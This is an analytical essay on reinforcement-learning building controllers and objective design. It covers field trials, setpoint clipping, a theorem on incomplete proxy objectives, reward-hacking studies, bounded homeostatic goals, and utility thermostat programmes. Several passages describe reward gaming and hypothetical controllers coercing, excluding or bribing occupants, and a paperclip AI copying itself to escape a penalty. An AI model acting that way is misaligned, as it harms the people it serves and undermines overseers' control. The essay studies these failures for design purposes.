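These data did not include indoor temperature either. The agent's actions, from -5 to +5, changed a made-up temperature signal instead of the temperature of a real room. The same personal model then predicted whether the person would be satisfied, without feedback from the person.

Ihianle and colleagues compared three learning methods:

- **Q-learning**, which estimates the long-term value of each action, chose "no change" about 98% of the time. It matched people's recorded preferences 69% of the time, but only because most people wanted no change. Its kappa, a score on which zero means no better than chance, was slightly below zero.
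- **A contextual bandit**, which considers only the next reward, achieved the highest predicted comfort, about 0.70, but its kappa was only about 0.05.
- **A deep Q-network**, which uses a neural network to estimate values, had the best agreement with people's answers, with a kappa of up to 0.13. Its predicted comfort was lower than the bandit's.

The method that did best on predicted comfort therefore differed from the one that best matched people's stated preferences. All three methods matched those preferences only weakly, which is unsurprising because the personal models were often little better than chance at distinguishing the three answers.

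The paper presents Q-learning as the most efficient method, with an average adjustment of about 2.6 °C. That figure is hard to reconcile with the actions, because an agent that acts 2% of the time, by at most five units, adjusts by no more than about 0.1 units on average.

### Trials in real buildings

Few RL controllers have been tested outside simulation. The best-known commercial trials were run by DeepMind and Google with Trane Technologies at two facilities. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) report energy savings of about 9% and 13%, and describe keeping the equipment within its operating constraints as one of the main difficulties. These savings are much smaller than many reported from simulations, and closer to the 15% average for the more reliable commercial tests of MPC.

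Later studies tested RL on other kinds of equipment. In their 2026 review of earlier trials, Manjavacas and colleagues mention an agent in a real radiant ceiling system that reduced the load on the panels by 33% compared with a baseline controller. However, they describe commercial RL controllers as virtually non-existent.

Their own trial took place in an occupied house in Madrid with a heat pump and underfloor heating. Every half hour, the agent set the water temperature and opened or closed each zone's valve. The team trained it on 200 simulated heating seasons in a detailed model of the house, then ran it for 13 days, from 24 March to 5 April 2026.

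The agent kept the rooms mostly within the bands that the occupants had chosen. The temperature in one bathroom and dressing area briefly exceeded the limit, by less than 1 °C. The spring sun often brought several rooms close to the upper limit, even with the valves closed. Mild weather made this an easy test of heating, and the team ran no conventional controller for comparison. The trial therefore shows that the agent could run a real house, but not that it saved energy there.

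The house also differed from the simulator in ways that mattered:

- Two of the measurements that the agent had relied on in simulation were unavailable, so the team had to retrain it without them.
- Steam from showers spread through open bathroom doors and produced humidity readings unlike any in training. The team extended the model to include it.
- Wireless relays sometimes lost their connection, which could leave a valve in the wrong position until the next half-hourly decision.
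- Occupants changed the setpoint, felt no immediate difference because the floor warms slowly, and changed it again. The team gave them advice on using the system, but they didn't follow it consistently.

The team had also given the agent more control than it needed for comfort. In an earlier simulation, an agent that set only the water temperature, with ordinary proportional control of the valves, did about as well as one that controlled everything. The team chose full control partly because the real house would lack those automatic valves, but mainly to study what an agent could do with maximum control. The designers themselves expanded the agent's control, and this brought no clear gain in comfort or energy use.

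### Limits outside the agent

Instead of putting a price on violations, an engineer can place the limit in ordinary control software between the agent and the equipment.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four places where RL can attach to a building's controls. It can tune an existing PID controller, replace it, work together with MPC, or choose setpoints for the existing controls to follow. Choosing setpoints leaves the most room for a simple safeguard. In Boitel and Zhang's design, the agent proposes a change $\Delta$ to the current setpoint, and the software clips the result to a safe range:

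$$T_{set}^{new} = \min\big(T_{max},\ \max(T_{min},\ T_{set} + \Delta)\big)$$

If the allowed range is 21 to 25 °C and the agent selects 27 °C, the thermostat receives 25 °C. The existing PID controller then operates the heat pump as usual. In the earlier calculation, clipping the cooling setpoint at 26 °C would remove the gain from an energy weight of 0.75, because the agent could no longer reach the temperatures that increased its reward. Ziadi and colleagues' limit of 30 °C is four degrees too high to have this effect.

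An agent can still be useful with clipping. In simulations of three connected zones, the total cost of Boitel and Zhang's agent was 67.9% lower than that of a constant setpoint and 14.5% higher than that of MPC. The cost included penalties for discomfort and for running equipment at its limits, so the 67.9% reduction is not an energy saving. The constant setpoint was also a weak baseline because it did not respond to electricity prices or occupancy.

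The safeguard covers only the setpoint, so it does nothing for the person at the sunny window desk.

As with MPC, air quality needs its own limit if the agent also controls the outdoor air supply. The building's ordinary controls can enforce this limit with a rule that opens the dampers whenever carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million (ppm), overriding the agent if necessary.

A person at a desk breathes out roughly 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide a second. If the outdoor air contains 420 ppm, keeping the indoor level at 1,000 ppm takes

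$$\frac{0.005}{(1000-420)\times10^{-6}} \approx 8.6\ \text{litres per second}$$

for each person, or about 18 cubic feet per minute (cfm). At the old minimum of 5 cfm, the level would eventually reach about 2,500 ppm, so the rule would step in long before then. Carbon dioxide builds up slowly enough for a controller that checks every few minutes to respond in time. The rule would still miss fumes from new furniture in an empty room, because it measures people's breath.

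Engineers can also inspect what an agent has learned before they use it in a building. Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues, in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, recorded an agent's actions in a simulated office and averaged them into a fixed schedule. Averaging over blocks of up to eight hours lost little of the agent's advantage over the existing schedule. A building manager can read such a schedule and reject a bad setting, which is much harder with a neural network. Even a single average setting for a whole week beat the existing schedule, so part of the agent's advantage came from how poor that schedule was.

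Ziadi and colleagues tried to prove that an agent would keep the temperature between 20 and 26 °C. They estimated that the next temperature could differ by up to about 1 °C between a state the simulation had visited and a similar one it hadn't. If every simulated temperature is at least that far inside the limits, temperatures in the similar states must stay inside them too. They retrained the PPO agent with a comfort weight of 0.99 for this proof, so it does not cover the SAC agent that saved 27.6% of the energy. The proof also requires simulated temperatures between about 21 and 25 °C, but as evidence they report only that the temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C.

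## Narrow and open-ended objectives compared

A thermostat set to 22 °C behaves in a way that fits at least three goals: keeping the sensor reading at 22 °C, keeping the room at 22 °C, or bringing the whole world to 22 °C, starting with the only part it can heat. People often attribute the second goal to it when they say that it wants the room to be at 22 °C. On an ordinary day, all three goals lead to the prediction that the heating will come on when the reading falls.

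Controlling a sensor's reading and keeping a room warm can require different actions when something unusual happens. If someone puts an ice lolly on the sensor, the thermostat heats a room that is already warm, so its goal can't be the room's temperature. But if its goal were the reading, a small heater taped to the sensor would serve that goal just as well as heating the room, and a thermostat has no way to compare the two. If a relay breaks and the heating stays off, we could say that the thermostat's goal is still warmth and it needs a repair, or that its goal is now cold. The wiring doesn't show which description is correct. The device has a rule that connects a reading to a switch, and people supply the goal when they describe it.

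Ambiguity between the sensor reading and the room temperature does little harm in a device that can only open a valve. It matters in a controller that plans, because the controller predicts the score of each available action and picks the best, so its designer has to specify what the score measures. The objectives "the sensor reads 22 °C" and "the room is at 22 °C" lead to different choices when one of the actions affects only the sensor.

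### Five objectives with one valve

The table compares the objectives by what the controller reads, which actions improve its score, and which of those actions have results that people would object to. It covers the example office in winter, where the only actuator is a heating valve.

| Objective | What the controller reads | How the valve improves the score | Unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|---|
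| Sensor at 22 °C | Air temperature at the wall | Opens below 22 °C, closes above it | The desk deep in the room stays cool, at a PMV of -0.81 |
| PMV of zero at the desk deep in the room | Four measurements, plus assumed clothing and activity | Warms the office to about 24.7 °C | PMV at the window desk rises to about +0.9 |
| Neutral votes | Votes on a phone | Follows the votes | People who give up voting count as content |
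| Least energy within a band of 23 to 26 °C | The wall sensor and an energy meter | Holds the office at 23 °C | The desk deep in the room stays at about -0.5 all winter |
| "Keep occupants comfortable" | Whatever evidence the designer connects | Warms the office to some compromise | One desk is still too warm or too cool |

When a controller can adjust only one valve, every unwelcome result is a room at the wrong temperature for somebody. People can usually notice this, and a manager can correct it. Control based on occupants' comfort votes is a partial exception, because when people stop voting, the manager sees no sign of a problem.

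The vaguest of the five objectives is no more dangerous than the others here. A controller that weighed all the available evidence of comfort might well choose the best temperature. Asking which actions improve the score also reveals a different fault, which is that hardly any action affects some scores, such as the PIRS comfort term based on outdoor temperature.

### The same objectives with more actions

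Now suppose the designer also lets the controller message occupants, control door locks and room bookings, and spend from a budget.

| Objective | Welcome new actions | Unwelcome new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor at 22 °C | Ask people to shut the door; buy a more reliable valve | Lock out whoever keeps opening the window; buy a heater for the sensor |
| PMV of zero | Buy a fan or a desk heater | Order people into jackets |
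| Neutral votes | Ask someone who voted "cold" whether there is a draught | Pay for neutral votes; bar people who often complain |
| Least energy within a band | Buy insulation | Crowd more people into the room; close the office on cold days |
| "Keep occupants comfortable" | All of the above | Collect bodily data without limit; choose who may work there; persuade people that they are comfortable |

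The crowding reduces the need for heating because people give off heat. In the earlier example, the heating had to supply 500 watts when it was 2 °C outside. About two-thirds of a desk worker's 125 watts warms the room directly, and the rest leaves mostly as moisture, so six more people would let the controller turn the heating off. The jackets work because clothing is an input to PMV. Sending a message that suggests wearing a jacket is harmless, but a controller that also ran the door locks could use them to force people to wear one.

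The concern that a building controller could influence occupants' votes also applies to much more capable AI. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on how future AI systems might acquire their goals, warns that a system rewarded for human feedback could score higher by forcing people to give good feedback. Replacing feedback with signs of happiness or distress doesn't help, because the system could force or alter those too. The essay offers to explain how a system could game any reward readers propose for supporting human well-being. No building controller is close to being able to do this, but a voting app that could send gift cards would need little ability to learn that they improve the votes.

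The most general way to improve a score that depends on people is to control the doors. A controller that keeps the office empty gets no "cold" votes and has no dissatisfied occupants, so it can keep the heating low.

A working valve can satisfy the sensor objective but not the others. Once the reading is 22 °C, the controller can't raise its score by sending a message, operating a lock or making a purchase, so connecting it to more systems gives it no further useful actions. Unwelcome actions can raise the score only when the valve can't hold the setpoint, for instance because someone keeps opening a window.

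A stopping point helps only if the controller can reach it. Predicted mean vote (PMV) has a target of zero, but one heat source can't bring two unevenly heated desks to zero at once, and people who disagree about the temperature will never all vote neutral. A controller scored on both desks, or on everybody's votes, therefore always has some error left to reduce. If it also controlled the doors, it could reduce that error by keeping a dissatisfied person out of the room.

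### A theorem on incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when optimising an incomplete objective is bound to end badly. In its model, a state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ attributes that people value, such as warmth, fresh air and money saved. People's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Someone gives a machine a proxy score that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine maximises that score.

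Choose any level of utility $u$, however low. The theorem guarantees that the machine will eventually bring utility down to $u$ or below, if these conditions hold:

- The score omits at least one attribute.
- The score is continuous and strictly increasing, so more of anything it counts always raises it.
- Giving up some of an omitted attribute always frees enough resources to gain a little more of a counted one.
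- For every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- The lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states with utility of at least $u$. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a counted one raises the score, so a machine that maximises the score can't stop at any state with utility of at least $u$. Conversely, without compactness, a machine can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

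The office can illustrate the pattern. Suppose a controller lets the room fall $x$ degrees below 24.7 °C, where people at the desk deep in the room would be neutral. Say that each degree saves energy worth 1 unit and that the discomfort costs $0.2x^2$ units, so that

$$U = x - 0.2x^2$$

Utility rises to 1.25 at 2.5 degrees below neutral, returns to zero at 5 degrees and then keeps falling. A controller scored only on energy keeps lowering the temperature until the heating is off. In the heat-balance example, the room would settle at 12 °C, which is 12.7 degrees below neutral, with a utility of about -20. Utility can't fall further because the weather and the people indoors keep the room from getting colder. This is why the theorem needs the last condition.

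The compactness condition is about people and the world, so it doesn't depend on which objective the designer chooses. The other four do:

| Condition | Hold the sensor at 22 °C | Use the least energy within a band |
|---|---|---|
| The score omits something people value | Yes | Yes |
| More of what it counts is always better | No, 22 °C is best | Yes, less energy always scores higher |
| Giving up something omitted always buys a better score | No, once the reading is 22 °C | Yes, until the equipment is off |
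| The omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm | Rarely, with only a valve | Yes, for example fresh air, if the controller also runs the dampers |

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a setpoint that the controller can fully meet. Such a setpoint isn't necessarily a good objective, since the person deep in the room is still cool, but once it is met, sacrificing more of what it omits doesn't improve the controller's performance on it.

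A small change of wording can make the theorem apply again. If the instruction is to hold the reading ever closer to 22 °C, more precision always scores higher. The theorem's conditions can then all hold if the equipment can approach perfect precision but never reach it, and each improvement reduces something the score omits, such as quiet or fresh air. A band prevents this because every reading inside it earns the same score.

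Adding an energy term to a band restores the missing conditions. The ventilation cuts after 1973 were the kind of trade the proof describes, because they gave up fresh air to save energy. Energy use has a floor, since equipment that is already off can't save any more. Cost has no such floor once a building can earn money by selling stored electricity or by cutting its demand when the grid is short of power.

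The theorem describes where optimisation ends if nobody stops it. It doesn't rule out large gains along the way, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommendation system, utility rises before it falls. The trials of model predictive control are consistent with that early rise. The controllers in those trials could change temperatures by a few degrees and do little else, and they saved energy with little measured loss of comfort.

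One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold every omitted attribute at its current level while the machine improves the rest, so that any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. Engineers do this for a single attribute when they set a hard minimum for outdoor air. Doing it for every omitted attribute is harder because nobody has a full list of what to protect.

The other remedy is to revise the score regularly. At each review, people choose the attributes where a given amount of resources would currently do the most good. Utility then rises, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources, moves slowly between reviews and doesn't interfere with people's ability to change the score. Rooms change slowly enough for this, and a manager who resets the temperature after a cold week already does a simple version of it. The guarantee assumes that the manager knows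 what people currently value most, and a century of comfort research has shown that this is difficult to know.

### Reward hacking, from 2022 to 2026

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose and a video game. They then judged the agents by the reward a designer would have meant.

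Five of the nine flawed rewards led to poor results on the true reward. In four of those, behaviour changed abruptly as the neural networks got larger. One agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic instead of short journey times. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging car on the slip road, which let the many cars already on the motorway go faster but left the people in the stopped car stuck there.

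Pan and colleagues sort the flaws into three types, all of which have appeared in building control:

- **Wrong weights**, such as the energy weight that made it pay to leave the comfort band.
- **A different measure of the same goal**, such as air temperature in place of comfort.
- **Too small an area**, such as one wall sensor for two unlike desks.

Wrong weights caused poor results in one of four cases, and the other two types of flaw did so in four of five. Nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that designers should worry more about what they measure than about how they weight it. In most of the cases, the flawed reward was strongly correlated with the true one. A comfort index that tracks people's votes well in past data could therefore still make a poor reward, because an agent may find conditions in which the index no longer matches how people would vote.

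Those agents were small and ran only in simulation. Four years later, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning in *AI Finds A Way*, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. In one, an agent in a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations to feign success. Dharna and colleagues conclude that large models trained on internet data have not solved the problem and can "supercharge" it. They selected the accounts because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such behaviour occurs, but it is good evidence that greater ability alone hasn't made systems do what their designers meant.

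### The case for bounded goals

If trouble comes from scores that can always go higher, one answer is to use scores that can't. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should work more like living things, which keep temperature, hunger and other variables within a range. A simple score of this kind is

$$\text{score} = -\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

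where $x_i$ is the current value of each variable, $x_i^*$ its target and $w_i$ its weight. Too much counts against the system as well as too little. When every variable is close to its target, the system can rest. Pihlakas adds that such a system should expect people to change the targets, and so has little reason to resist when they do.

Squaring also spreads discomfort more evenly. At 22 °C, the two desks in the example office have PMVs of -0.81 and zero. Warming the room a little moves one desk closer to neutral and the other equally far away from it, so the sum of the two distances stays at 0.81, and a controller minimising that sum gains nothing. A controller minimising the sum of squares warms the office by about 1.35 °C, which leaves the desks at roughly -0.4 and +0.4 and reduces the sum of squares from 0.66 to 0.33.

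Occupant discomfort doesn't fall to zero, so the system never fully stops adjusting. Pihlakas recognises that a system could keep working forever on a target nobody can meet, and says that designers may have to give up some targets. In the office, that means accepting thermal sensation within a band around neutral at each desk.

A harder objection is that a bounded goal can still reward endless checking. Suppose the goal is to be certain that the room is between 21 and 23 °C, and that each thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If one thermometer reads 22 °C, the probability that the room is inside the range is about 95%. If two independent thermometers average 22 °C, the probability is about 99.5%, and with four it is about 99.99%. Although the temperature range is bounded, the probability never reaches 100%, so another thermometer always helps a little. A spare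 boiler or a lock on the window would also help, by making the temperature less likely to leave the range.

A commenter on Pihlakas's essay extends this point with the example of an AI whose only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. A small penalty for effort stops it from building a fortress around the bin just to be very slightly more certain of meeting the goal. But it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the penalty, and the copy would build the fortress.

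Pihlakas replies that copying has a downside for the original system, which should be responsible for what the copy does, and that a system with several goals would find better uses for its resources than a thicker wall. Pihlakas adds that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably means to take them away, so the number doesn't have to stay at 100. Only this last point holds without further work by the designer, who would have to include responsibility for copies and the resources used on walls in the system's score for the first two to restrain it. Pihlakas accepts that bounded goals are necessary for safety but not sufficient.

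An ordinary thermostat avoids excessive checking because it doesn't account for uncertainty. It acts on its single sensor reading, even when that is wrong. A designer who wants a better controller can set limits on checking as well as on temperature, for instance by accepting 95% confidence and calibrating the sensor once a year.

A language model may not stay within a bound that is only stated in words. Pihlakas also reports tests with colleagues in which language models had to keep simple quantities near their targets over many steps. The models often did well at first, then drifted into pushing one quantity as high as possible, and usually didn't recover. This is a good reason to enforce the temperature band in separate software when a language model controls a building.

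### Utilities and home thermostats

Control systems have expanded in practice, and home thermostats are a well-documented case. On 16 June 2021, during hot weather in Texas, the utility CenterPoint Energy tested its ability to cut demand between 2 and 5 p.m. It notified EnergyHub, which manages thermostats for utilities, and EnergyHub changed the setpoints in enrolled homes. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) quotes EnergyHub as saying that its programme raises setpoints by up to four degrees Fahrenheit (2.2 °C) and that anyone can opt out at any time. A Galveston resident whose home became uncomfortably hot found the change in the thermostat's activity log.

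A television host claimed that power companies had adjusted customers' thermostats without permission. Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, rated the claim false because customers had enrolled for a chance to win $5,000 towards their energy bills. Some, however, had not understood what they were agreeing to. One Houston family, whose thermostat had come with a home security package, "woke up sweating".

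The thermostats still held whatever setpoint they had. People had used contracts and software to give the utility and its contractor the power to choose that setpoint, for a purpose that the thermostat doesn't measure. San Antonio's utility had run such a programme since 2003, and by 2021 it could adjust about 150,000 thermostats to save 128 megawatts, or roughly 850 watts each.

In Texas, a customer who was too hot could turn the thermostat back down, but thousands of customers in Colorado temporarily lost that option. In August 2022, the utility Xcel confirmed that 22,000 customers in its voluntary programme could not change their thermostats for hours during an "energy emergency", according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. One was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), and some people reported 88 °F (31 °C) at home. A similar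 complaint about Xcel circulated in August 2026, but The Daily Dot could not verify it in *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026).

Cutting peak demand is an open-ended aim for the companies that do it. If each home contributes a limited amount, they can gain more only by enrolling more homes or devices. Everyday Electric, formerly Renew Home, manages thermostats in the United States. In October 2026 it bought a company that connects electric cars to energy services. It described the purchase as an expansion from heating and cooling to a "whole-home" virtual power plant, a network of household devices that a company coordinates to relieve the grid (Everyday Electric, 2026). In *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches 'whole-home' virtual power plant*, Martucci (2026) reports that the chief executive argues this reduces the need for new power stations and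 holds down costs for all customers.

A month earlier, the Californian utility PG&E had announced a programme with Google and others that aims to enrol more than 20,000 devices already in people's homes, and new batteries and heat pumps, according to Rewiring America (2026), one of the partners. Companies decided on both expansions. Whether they are good for a household depends on terms such as the payment and whether the person at home can override the controls.

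### Building-wide AI agents

Commercial buildings are going through a similar change. In October 2026 Honeywell introduced Forge Cognition, a set of AI agents that analyse alarms, predict equipment faults and coordinate actions across a building's systems. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) lists pilots at sites including an Nvidia campus, a Dubai hotel, a Singapore shopping centre and an American university. Customers can run the agents in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override them at any time.

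Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026) reports that R-Zero, which adds AI to existing building controls, tracks more than 97,000 live data streams across its sites. Its software ranks inefficiencies by how much money they waste, recommends corrections and can adjust ventilation automatically to match occupancy. In hospital offices it reportedly saved about 30% of heating and cooling energy with 99% "temperature satisfaction", which could refer either to occupants' answers or to temperature readings that stayed within a set range. R-Zero plans to add data from boilers and chillers in the coming months.

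Saving money has no natural end, so this objective will always justify another data stream. But R-Zero's managers decided to add boilers and chillers, and Honeywell's customers choose the mode its agents run in. None of these accounts describes a controller that gave itself a new sensor, actuator or goal, and nobody appears to have documented a building controller doing so.

That record is reassuring about ordinary controllers, which cannot add to their fixed list of actions. It is much weaker evidence about agents that can write messages or place orders, because few buildings have had them for long. People have also had good reasons for most expansions of scope so far, and an agent that recommends its own next sensor could widen its scope with their approval at every step.

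### A clause that ranks comfort below health

Engineers can also limit an objective by stating what it may never override. The 2017 edition of ASHRAE Standard 55, *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy*, forbids using the standard to "override any safety, health, or critical process requirements". BDCnetwork, a news site for the building industry, lists the clause among the changes from the 2013 edition, and ASHRAE kept it in the 2020 edition.

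The clause matters because Standard 55 is an incomplete objective. Its stated scope excludes air quality, noise, lighting and contaminants, and its comfort conditions apply to healthy adults. On a very hot day, an operator could hold the temperature more easily by closing the outdoor air dampers, and the comfort calculation would not penalize this. The clause prevents the operator from using the comfort standard to justify going below the required ventilation, so it protects health without requiring that health be measured or weighed against temperature.

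It works in only one direction, since it doesn't stop an energy target from overriding health. It binds the people who apply the standard, but it doesn't affect software until an engineer turns it into a hard constraint.
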